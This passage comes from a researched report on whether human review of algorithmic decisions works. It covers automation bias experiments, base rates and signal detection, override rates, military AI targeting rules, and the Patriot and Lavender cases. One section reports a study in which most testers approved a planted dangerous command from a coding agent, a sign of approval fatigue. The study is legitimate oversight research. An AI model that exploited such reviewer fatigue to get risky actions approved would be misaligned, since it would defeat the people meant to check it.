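The researchers then repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants, who did not show the stereotyped pattern. The study took place shortly after the childcare benefits scandal, in which Dutch authorities had relied on an algorithm with discriminatory results. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result is weak evidence about officials in a country without such a scandal, or about Dutch officials ten years later.

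The finding of "no automation bias" also depends on the comparison. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc asked whether people defer to an algorithm more than to a human expert, so people who followed both too readily would show no bias. That comparison is more relevant to an agency that replaces an outside expert's report with a score. Skitka and her colleagues compared people who had a computer with people who had none, which is more relevant when the score replaces the judgment of the agency's own staff.

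*'Just like I thought'* (2023) reports a study in which Dutch police officers received recommendations from a realistic mock system for predictive policing. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations did not increase their trust. If their intuitions are good, officers will reject some bad advice, but they will miss any error that they would have made themselves. A fair system also will not correct officers' prejudices if they ignore it whenever it disagrees with them.

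The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI system. In its experiment, 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one that was fair. Decisions made with the fair AI showed less gender bias, but participants' own biases still affected those decisions. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Some may therefore have noticed the discrimination but not thought it was their job to correct it. If so, better training in spotting errors would not change their behavior.

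### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment on a military task. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's. Participants completed five practice rounds and then ten real ones, in which they had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly or wholly obscured aircraft. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. The researchers told them the advice came from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and described that source as either extensively tested or still in testing.

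Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds in which they received advice. The estimated chance of switching after AI advice was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them aware of its limits.

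Switching can turn a wrong answer into a right one, though, and most participants needed help. On average they got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than they would have by guessing. It is sensible for someone that unskilled to follow advice from a well-tested algorithm. A measure in the appendix comes closer to measuring who catches mistakes. It counts only switches that corrected a wrong answer on good advice or spoiled a right answer on bad advice. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of helpful switches rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their background in AI increased.

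In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took part in the same experiment. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the public sample. They report that the cadets were less prone to automation bias and better at judging when to trust the algorithm. They attribute the difference to military education and exposure to AI, but acknowledge they cannot prove this.

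Other factors could explain this result. The cadets had chosen a military career and passed a selective admissions process, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. They also answered about two years after the public did, when chatbots had become much more familiar. The result is still useful evidence against assuming that soldiers will simply follow an AI system's advice, but a twelve-minute survey of cadets may not predict how officers behave ten hours into a shift.

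### When the pair does worse than the machine

An agency also needs to know whether adding a person improves decisions overall, because reviewers can wrongly change good suggestions as well as correct bad ones. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well people did with the AI. In more than 95 percent of the human–AI arrangements, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

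To compare different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues expressed each result in standard deviations, a measure of how much scores normally vary. People with AI scored 0.64 standard deviations higher than people alone, a fairly large improvement, but 0.23 lower than either the people or the AI alone, whichever did better. A new system can therefore improve an agency's decisions even when its staff make the system's decisions worse.

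The result depended mostly on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. When people were better, people and AI together outperformed either alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, they did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. One of the experiments shows this well because it used the same interface and participant pool for several tasks, and the AI was right 73 percent of the time on each. The first two rows below come from that experiment, and the last row shows the result for the language model that Recchia and colleagues tested.

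| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spot fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identify birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Answer law, medicine and Lojban questions | 55% | 75% | 71% |

Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesise that people who know birds can probably tell when the AI has misidentified one. In their account, people who cannot recognise a fake review have little basis for deciding when to overrule an AI that can, so many of their corrections make things worse. This fits the emissions experiment, where participants caught errors they could see and missed those that required knowledge they lacked.

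An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022) seemed to show that people working with a language model could answer questions better than either could alone. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that on questions of factual knowledge, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suspect that participants had succeeded partly by answering themselves when they knew the answer and deferring to the model otherwise. This works well only as long as people know things that the model doesn't.

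As AI improves, it will outperform people at more tasks, so the unfavourable case will become more common. But a reviewer can also have better information than the system. Jonas may be much worse than the model at finding patterns in 50,000 claims but much better at judging Ana's claim, provided he opens her payslip. Vaccaro and colleagues also found that results depended on the type of task. The losses came from decisions among fixed options, which is how most official review works. Creative work such as writing showed a small average gain, but it was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

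These averages are too limited to settle policy. They cover research up to mid-2023, and Recchia and colleagues note that the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone show no overall loss or gain. They also measure only performance on the task. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still be worth having because they can hear Ana's side, give her reasons or answer for the decision.

### Do online volunteers exaggerate the problem?

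Many participants in these experiments were online workers with no stake in the outcome. A caseworker who signs the decision letter might try harder and know more. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, looked for this difference in studies of AI that supports data analysis. They counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't, although their breakdown of the nine adds up to ten.

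Five of the studies that found automation bias paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to do unfamiliar tasks, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Two others tested experts on tasks unrelated to their work, such as having medical students label articles by topic. The remaining three had experts do realistic work and found much weaker evidence of bias. All four studies that found no bias also tested experts on the kind of task they normally do. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the automation bias in the literature comes from participants who had no reason to check carefully.

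This is a serious objection, but it rests on about a dozen studies, and counting how many found an effect ignores how large and precise each study was. The groups also differed in more than expertise. Most of the studies that found the bias involved predicting the future, where any reviewer has less to check the system's answer against. Only 12 of the 41 entries in the survey's overview tested the experts the system was intended for, so there is little evidence about experts either way.

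Other results count against the idea that volunteers simply don't try. The online workers who checked emissions tables spent nearly a minute on each, some wrote to the researchers that they found the work interesting, and the offer of a bonus did not improve their accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues found that participant type had no significant effect on how a person and an AI together performed compared with the better of the two alone, though this is not a measure of automation bias. The Joint Research Centre's participants were professionals making familiar kinds of decision, and they still followed the discriminatory AI.

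Experts doing their own work probably catch more errors than volunteers, mainly because they know the rules that an outsider has to look up. Their expertise helps only with the errors it covers. An experienced benefits officer should recognise back pay immediately, but has no special ability to notice that the system flags people from one ethnic group too often.

### From the laboratory to the office

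Catch rates in the laboratory can be higher or lower than in real use. More than half the scored suggestions in the emissions experiment were wrong, as were half the parole recommendations. People who see that many errors have good reason to stay alert. Many real systems are wrong much less often. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Catch rates in these experiments may therefore be higher than in an office where most suggestions are correct.

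On the other hand, participants have no colleagues to ask, no case history and nobody to answer to. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) summarises earlier research in which accountability to others reduced automation bias, while complex tasks and time pressure could increase over-reliance. Jonas has to answer for his letters, but he also has a thousand alerts a month. No experiment here combined accountability with a heavy workload, so the results can't be used to predict the net effect, let alone the percentage of false alerts he will catch.

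The experiments are more useful for predicting which errors reviewers will miss than how often they will miss them. A reviewer is likely to catch a figure that doesn't match the file, but to miss a correct figure that the system has misinterpreted or a suggestion that confirms a prejudice. An agency could use this to predict where its own reviewers will fail, even without knowing how often.

A command post differs even more from a survey about obscured aircraft. Its crew may have several sensors, rules of engagement and a chain of command, but they may also fear for their lives. They can make mistakes by distrusting the machine as well as by trusting it. In 1988 the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down a passenger plane, Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress,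 rejected that identification.

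## Why does human review become a formality?

Review can become a formality without anyone intending it. Reviewers may be competent and legally free to disagree, yet change almost nothing, because earlier decisions about the system determine how many alerts they receive, what they can see and how hard it is for them to disagree.

### Where the false alerts come from

Suppose a system screens 100,000 benefit claims, of which 1 percent (the base rate) are fraudulent. The system flags 90 percent of the fraudulent claims and 5 percent of the honest ones, so its vendor could truthfully advertise that it classifies 95 percent of claims correctly. It flags 900 of the 1,000 fraudulent claims, but also 4,950 of the 99,000 honest ones. Reviewers therefore receive 5,850 alerts, of which about 85 percent are false.

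If reviewers reject half of the false alerts and a tenth of the true ones, they confirm 810 fraudulent claims and 2,475 honest ones as fraud. This spares another 2,475 people a false accusation, but 75 percent of the confirmed cases are wrong. To lower that share to 10 percent while still confirming 810 true cases, reviewers would have to reject about 98 percent of the false alerts, letting through only 90. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants caught only 82 percent of even the simplest errors.

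If 20 percent of claims were fraudulent, only 11 percent of the confirmed cases would be wrong with the same system and reviewers. A trial with a much higher share of fraudulent claims than the office normally receives will therefore make the review look much safer than it is.

At 20 minutes each, the 5,850 alerts would take 1,950 hours to review, about a year's work for one full-time employee. If the agency has only a tenth of that time, each alert gets two minutes, which is enough to read a screen but not to ask a claimant for a payslip and study it. The agency could instead use those 195 hours to check 585 alerts properly, but it would then have to decide which 5,265 to drop. Giving every alert two minutes avoids that decision and lets the agency say that a human reviewed each case.

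Performance targets can also discourage careful review. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records, and discrepancies often led to debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, many processed them without proper review, partly because internal policies and targets put the number of notices ahead of their accuracy. By its account, these employees had the authority and knowledge to override the system. More training or authority would therefore not have solved the problem.

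### Nothing new to look at

More time helps only if the reviewer can learn something the system did not use. If Jonas's screen shows only Ana's score, her declared income and the tax file, twenty minutes of review will give the same result as two. He needs a source that does not depend on the tax file, such as the payslip or Ana herself.

An alert also influences where a reviewer looks. In *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (2025), Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues tested certified airport screeners with X-ray images of cabin bags. A simulated detector drew a red frame around anything that might be an explosive. Screeners missed more knives when the frame marked something harmless elsewhere in the bag. An alert about June wages might similarly lead Jonas to study the wages and overlook a note in the file saying that the employer paid late.

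### Sensitivity and decision threshold

Signal detection theory attributes a reviewer's mistakes to two separate factors: how well the reviewer can tell true alerts from false ones, and how much evidence the reviewer demands before confirming. Each file gives Jonas an impression of how suspicious the claim is. Fraudulent claims look more suspicious on average, but some honest ones look worse than some fraudulent ones. The standard model represents the two groups as overlapping bell curves of equal width. *Sensitivity*, or d′, is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. The *decision threshold*, also called the criterion, is the level of suspicion above which Jonas confirms.

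To calculate sensitivity, one needs the share of true alerts that reviewers confirm and the share of false alerts that they confirm:

d′ = z(true alerts confirmed) − z(false alerts confirmed)

Here z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The reviewers in the example confirm 90 percent of true alerts and 50 percent of false ones, so their sensitivity is 1.28 − 0 = 1.28. If they become stricter without getting better at telling cases apart, they reject more of both kinds. The table shows what would happen to the 5,850 alerts.

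| Reviewers | Sensitivity | False alerts rejected | True alerts rejected | True and false cases confirmed | Confirmed cases that are wrong | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 1.28 | 50% | 10% | 810 and 2,475 | 75% | 44% |
| Stricter | 1.28 | 90% | 50% | 450 and 495 | 52% | 84% |
| Extremely strict | 1.28 | 99.96% | 98% | 16 and 2 | about 10% | 99.7% |
| Better at telling cases apart | 3.4 | 98% | 10% | 810 and 90 | 10% | 85% |

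Reviewers who simply demand stronger evidence before confirming fraud can meet the 10 percent target only by letting almost all the fraud through. To meet it and still confirm most of the fraud, they need a sensitivity of 3.4, compared with about 2.9 for the system across all 100,000 claims. Their cases are also harder, since every honest claim they see is one that the system mistook for fraud. They might reach that sensitivity with new evidence that settles the question, such as a payslip, but probably not by looking harder at the data the system has already used.

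### When the target is rare

People change their threshold when the thing they are looking for is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this rare-target effect in 2005. People missed 7 percent of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people demanded much more evidence before reporting one. This shift averaged 1.8 standard deviations, while people's ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change reliably. Expertise made no significant difference to the shift. However, smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so the average may be too high if small studies with weak results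 went unpublished.

The effect also appears in professionals' daily work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 old mammograms into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in their ordinary work and 12 percent in the session. All six readers in the session found seven of the 15 cancers missed earlier. The radiologists also knew the session was an experiment, but they presumably tried at least as hard when they believed the patients were real.

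Airport screeners show a similar pattern. Hopkin's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test with five sets of searches. Only the fourth set contained many banned objects. The screeners were better at spotting the objects in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth, when the objects were rare again.

The rare-target effect can make reviewers too trusting or too dismissive. If most of a system's proposals are right, its errors are the rare targets, and reviewers get used to finding nothing wrong. If most alerts are false, the true cases are rare, and reviewers may start to dismiss alerts, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. Huegli and colleagues report that modern explosives detectors raise a false alarm for 6 to 20 percent of harmless bags. Hardly any bag contains a bomb, so nearly every alarm is false.

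Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. Reviewers in an office seldom learn this, so laboratory results may overstate the effect on them. In some classification tasks without feedback, people shifted the other way and counted more borderline cases as true when true cases became rarer. Fraud reviewers who never learn how their cases turn out could similarly begin to treat ordinary mistakes as fraud.

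### Why it is safer to agree

Reviewers also adjust their threshold to the consequences they expect for themselves. Suppose Jonas cannot tell whether an alert is true and wants only to avoid blame. There are 5.5 false alerts for every true one, so he should reject it unless he expects more than 5.5 times as much blame for missing a fraud as for accusing an honest person. He may well expect that, because if he cancels an alert and the claim turns out to be fraudulent, the decision can be traced to him. If he wrongly confirms one, the mistake may be discovered only if the claimant appeals, and he can then point to the score. The EDPS notes that operators may avoid overriding a system for fear of the consequences if its recommendation later proves correct.

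An agency can create this pressure without punishing anyone. Caruso and colleagues describe an experiment on reading mammograms in which exaggerated feedback about missed cancers made people too ready to report cancer. A manager who tells reviewers about every fraud they let through, but never about the honest people they accused, may have the same effect.

The review procedure can discourage disagreement. If Jonas can confirm an alert with one click but must write an explanation to cancel it, a three-minute explanation takes up the time he would spend on one and a half other alerts. Participants in the emissions experiment likewise rejected less when rejecting took extra work. Requiring an explanation can make reviewers think more carefully, but requiring one only for disagreement also gives busy reviewers a reason to agree.

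An agency's general assurances may not reveal whether rejecting a recommendation takes more effort than accepting it. Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, dated August 2025, concerns tools that include IPIC, which recommends immigration cases for action. The ICO quotes the Home Office, the British interior ministry, as saying that staff may accept or reject each recommendation, are encouraged to reject inappropriate ones, and have no targets for either answer. If this is accurate, IPIC's users do not face the kind of targets that Robodebt's staff did. But the absence of targets does not show that rejecting takes as little effort as accepting. To find out, an investigator would have to compare the fields, clicks and approvals that each answer requires.

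### Skills that fade

Reviewers who start out well can get worse at the job. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation, which the EDPS quotes at length. Designers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the machine is working properly. Bainbridge thought operators could not do this in real time and could judge only whether the results seemed acceptable. Even that requires knowing what a normal case looks like. An experienced benefits officer learned this by processing whole claims, but a new colleague who has seen only alerts has not had that practice.

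In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) reports from his own social psychology research that people came to rely more on systems that gave them direct answers instead of helping them think a question through. When the systems later gave wrong guidance, this reliance made people less able to detect even obvious errors. He gives no figures, so the speed and size of the effect are unclear. He also argues that reliance can be a rational response to scarce time, productivity targets and superiors who endorse the system. If so, telling reviewers to be more vigilant will not help much while those conditions remain.

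### What an override rate can prove

An override rate alone rarely shows whether review has become a formality. If 98 percent of a system's proposals are right, a perfect reviewer overrides 2 percent. A reviewer who rejects every fiftieth case without reading it also overrides 2 percent, but catches only about one error in fifty. In the fraud example, 85 percent of the alerts are false, so an override rate of 2 percent would prove that review was failing.

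A high override rate doesn't prove that review works either. In the table, the stricter reviewers override 84 percent of alerts and the more sensitive ones 85 percent. Yet about half of the alerts the stricter group confirms are wrong, compared with a tenth for the more sensitive group.

To interpret an override rate, an agency must also measure:

- the share of the system's proposals that are wrong
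- the share of wrong proposals that reviewers reject
- the share of right proposals that reviewers reject

This requires someone to investigate a random sample of both confirmed and rejected cases without knowing what the reviewer decided. Appeals are a poor substitute, because many people with a good case never appeal. The agency should also sample claims that the system did not flag, including the 100 fraudulent ones it missed. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, so the agency should weigh the mistakes its reviewers prevent against those they introduce. In the example, they prevent 2,475 false accusations and wrongly clear 90 fraudulent claims.

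An agency can also plant cases whose answers it knows. Airports already do this by projecting images of banned objects into X-rays of real bags, and Evans and colleagues suggest that radiology departments could use planted cases for routine quality checks. A welfare office could add invented alerts caused by back pay to Jonas's queue and count how many he cancels. The planted cases must be rare, or they could make reviewers more alert than usual. Evans and colleagues added theirs so slowly that the share of mammograms showing cancer rose only from about 0.3 to 1 percent. This method also tests only for errors that somebody thought to plant.

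Records of reviewers' working time and the documents they opened can help explain why they miss planted errors. If they catch fewer errors late in a shift, fatigue is a likely cause. If they miss errors all day despite opening every document, the files may not contain the information they need.

### Approving an AI agent's actions

Recent data from programmers show how much planted errors can add to the information an override rate provides. Many programmers use AI agents, which carry out a task in a series of steps and may ask permission before running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of these requests. The override rate is therefore 3 percent, which could simply mean that nearly all the commands are safe.

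Anthropic commissioned a study with 1,053 paid professional testers. Each session included one permission request altered to show a clearly dangerous command, although approving it did no harm. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, caught it. The share fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This is a sign of approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows.

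The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Those who answered 50 requests may also have differed from those who saw the dangerous command early. Anthropic published the results to support its decision to replace most approvals with an automated check, which gave it an interest in showing that people review badly. But its usage data also suggest that people tire of permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62 percent of users have used that mode or turned off requests for commands of a certain kind.

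Users are much more critical when the agent presents a plan for approval, and reject 39 percent of plans. A plan raises fewer questions than a long series of commands, and users know better than the agent what they want done. Many of these rejections may reflect preferences rather than safety concerns, but they show that the same users do not approve everything the agent proposes.

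## What has human approval meant in AI-assisted military targeting?

Nobody can reverse a missile strike the way Ana can appeal against a wrong letter, so every useful check in targeting has to come before the decision point. The written rules of armed forces guarantee less than their usual answer to worries about AI, which is that a person makes the final decision.

### Judgment instead of approval

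The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Defense Department first issued in 2012 and last updated in 2023. It requires that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. A weapon counts as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires testing and a legal review, and senior officials must approve most of them before development and again before use.

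The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons allows a weapon to operate without a human in the loop if a commander exercised enough judgment beforehand in deciding where, when and against what to release it. The Pentagon often describes its policy as stricter than this. One official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may accurately describe practice, but the Pentagon could change the practice without violating the directive.

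The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains that, in the American view, the right amount of human input depends on the system, the mission and even the function within a single weapon. A system that defends a base against drones may need less than a loitering munition (a drone that circles while it looks for a target) over a city. This is reasonable, since a person may have no time to approve each shot at an incoming drone. But the directive does not specify how much judgment is appropriate for either system, and a CNN report carried by the television station KTVZ notes that this is open to interpretation. Commanders could therefore spend anywhere from ten seconds to an hour on each target and call it appropriate.

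The directive also covers only weapons. If a decision-support system proposes a building, an officer approves it, and an ordinary missile is fired at the coordinates, no autonomous weapon has been involved, even though software may have largely chosen the target. A draft from a House committee would close this gap. It would require the Pentagon to write or revise guidelines for AI that supports, recommends or "materially influence[s]" decisions about force, including the development of targets, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

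In June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that the memorandum calls for deploying AI while "maintaining rigorous oversight". The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. The 2023 text therefore remains the latest public version, and it is not known what a revision would change.

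Senator Ruben Gallego fears that the Pentagon will change its policy before thinking through the consequences. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the aircraft-identification experiments and earlier had the job of updating the directive at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he is less concerned. He expects the military to want reliable weapons regardless of the directive's wording, but he would still like Congress to write the human's central role into law. One reason to do so, according to a critic quoted by Small Wars Journal, is that the executive can reinterpret, waive or quietly revise a directive without asking Congress.

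British and NATO policies are similarly flexible. Britain's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could mean real-time supervision or limits that people set in advance, so the policy too allows a human out of the loop. NATO's 2021 principles of responsible use call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", clear human responsibility, and a way for people to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. None of these texts sets a minimum time for looking at a target or lists what the person must see.

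### What Congress may add

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill, finished on 10 June, keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but adds requirements for the systems themselves. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), human operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene and end its operation. The system would have to give them adequate data and record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. The draft would bar AI from any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but otherwise it largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

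The records could prove more useful than the phrase about judgment because they would let an investigator reconstruct what a reviewer saw. In all three cases below, that is harder to establish than who gave the order. The draft assigns the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that systems work under realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

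Other bills go further on particular points. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six Senate proposals. Elissa Slotkin's bill would require proof that AI used in attacks makes no more errors than trained human operators. Adam Schiff's would require tests with a realistic civilian presence and require operators to assess whether the output complies with the law. None of the six fully defines meaningful human control or specifies how much time, information and independence an operator needs.

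House members Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced a bipartisan bill in July. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that it would require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon. Because of the "or", a person on the loop might be enough. But commanders would also have to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. That is closer to what the research on reviewers supports than requiring approval alone.

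None of this was law by 22 October, when the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to put such safeguards in the 2027 defence bill. By early December there was no sign that the bill had become law, so the Senate committee's wording is still a proposal.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and works by consensus. At a session of its expert group in March 2026, more than 70 states supported a binding standard of human control or of "context-appropriate human judgment and control". The American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

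The Lieber Institute's article describes three arguments that American delegates make repeatedly. First, they say the law of war already requires human judgment when an attacker distinguishes fighters from civilians, weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage, and takes precautions. Second, they say a fixed standard would hamper armies that follow it against enemies who don't. Third, they say responsibility already rests with people, from a weapon's designers to its operators.

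The objection to a fixed standard is strongest against a single number, such as a minimum of five minutes per target, which would be absurd for a ship under missile attack, but it is weaker against rules that differ by function. The Lieber Institute's article, though fairly sympathetic to the American position, suggests minimum review protocols and stricter requirements for riskier functions. The argument about responsibility also does not address control, because a rule can make a commander answer for a strike without giving that commander any way to notice that the target is wrong.

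The convention's Review Conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, the text weakened over the last days. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028, but by two in the morning on Saturday the draft mandate was only to negotiate "an instrument", including prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold is a critic of the result, but the final wording matches his account of it.

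Under that wording, the expert group will develop an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether it is binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward", according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, though JURIST describes them as states that support or are open to negotiating one. Because the decision required consensus, the number of supporters did not affect the outcome.

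Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover software that proposes targets. The UN guidance that JURIST cites defines these weapons as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. That definition includes a Patriot battery in automatic mode, but not software that lists names or buildings for officers to approve one by one, however little the officers check.

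### Patriot, 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its radar tracks objects in the air, its software classifies them, and it can fire automatically or after an operator approves. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, the software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew saw the symbol for such a missile, apparently coming straight at them. They queried the aircraft's transponder, which identifies it to friendly forces, and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired.

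The inquiry found several causes. The transponder had probably failed. The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were much broader than the Iraqi threat required. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited information about other air traffic. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, with little attention to false alarms. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

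The crew did make a second check, but it could not distinguish a missile from a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder, because neither answers a transponder query. The crew needed a source that did not depend on the transponder, such as a data link to a headquarters that knew where allied aircraft were flying. They also thought they were under attack, which gave them good reason not to take the minute to look for one.

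The second shootdown, on 2 April, killed Nathan White, an American Navy pilot. Paul Scharre, who led the drafting of the original Directive 3000.09, describes it in *Army of None* (2018). The radar showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. As a precaution, a commander ordered the launchers moved from standby to ready, but did not order anyone to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready and hit White's F/A-18. In Scharre's account, the commander did not know that the order to ready the launchers was in effect the decision to fire.

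In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed to how many opportunities the Patriot system had for error. About 60 Patriot units were in the field and allied aircraft made 41,000 flights, so the radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, while Iraq fired few missiles. Even a tiny error rate would therefore produce false alerts, as in the fraud example, but crews would have only about a minute to review each one. The task force found that crews worked in a largely automatic way, which suited heavy missile attacks that did not come, and recommended more human oversight and control.

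### Lavender, 2023–2024

Official investigators in the Patriot cases could question the crews and examine the equipment, but most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. His article appeared in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call.

According to these officers, Lavender scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, by comparing them with known members. At its peak, it marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. As with Ana's fraud alerts, this number depended on a threshold someone had to choose, and the officers said the threshold changed. One said the training data had included civil defence workers, so the system could learn to flag people whose communication patterns merely resembled a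 militant's.

One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be an error. The officers said the army did not require them to examine the raw intelligence behind the machine's selections. At 20 seconds each, checking all 37,000 names would take one person about 26 eight-hour shifts.

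The army had reportedly approved this use after staff checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90 percent correct. If the same error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it would not have been militants or would have had only a loose connection to an armed group. Checking whether a target was male would not have removed any of the men among them. The estimate also assumes that the sample represented the whole list. If commanders later lowered the threshold to obtain more targets, the error rate would probably have been higher because the evidence for the added names would have been weaker.

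Errors could also occur after approval. Officers said that another program alerted them when a targeted man appeared to be at home, and that the army often bombed the house at night. Sometimes hours passed between the alert and the strike, and nobody confirmed that the man was still there. The officers also said that early in the war, commanders accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant. Checking identities perfectly would not have changed that limit, which was a human decision about how to use the system.

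The Israeli army rejects this account. It has said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one, and that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also says that its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and in its own orders.

The officers and the army disagree about what the software did and whether anyone checked its results. The officers' accounts reflect badly on their own conduct, so they are less likely to be invented, but six people may not represent the whole army. The army's denial is also weakened by an earlier public lecture, in 2023, by an officer who led data science work in its signals intelligence unit. He or she described a machine-learning tool that used known members of armed groups to find unknown ones. The lecture does not show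 how carefully anyone reviewed the results in Gaza. Logs of how long analysts spent on each name and what they opened could settle that, but the army has not released any. The Lieber Institute's article calls the 10 percent error rate "reported" but states the 20-second figure as fact, although both come from the officers' account, which the army disputes.

### Minab, 28 February 2026

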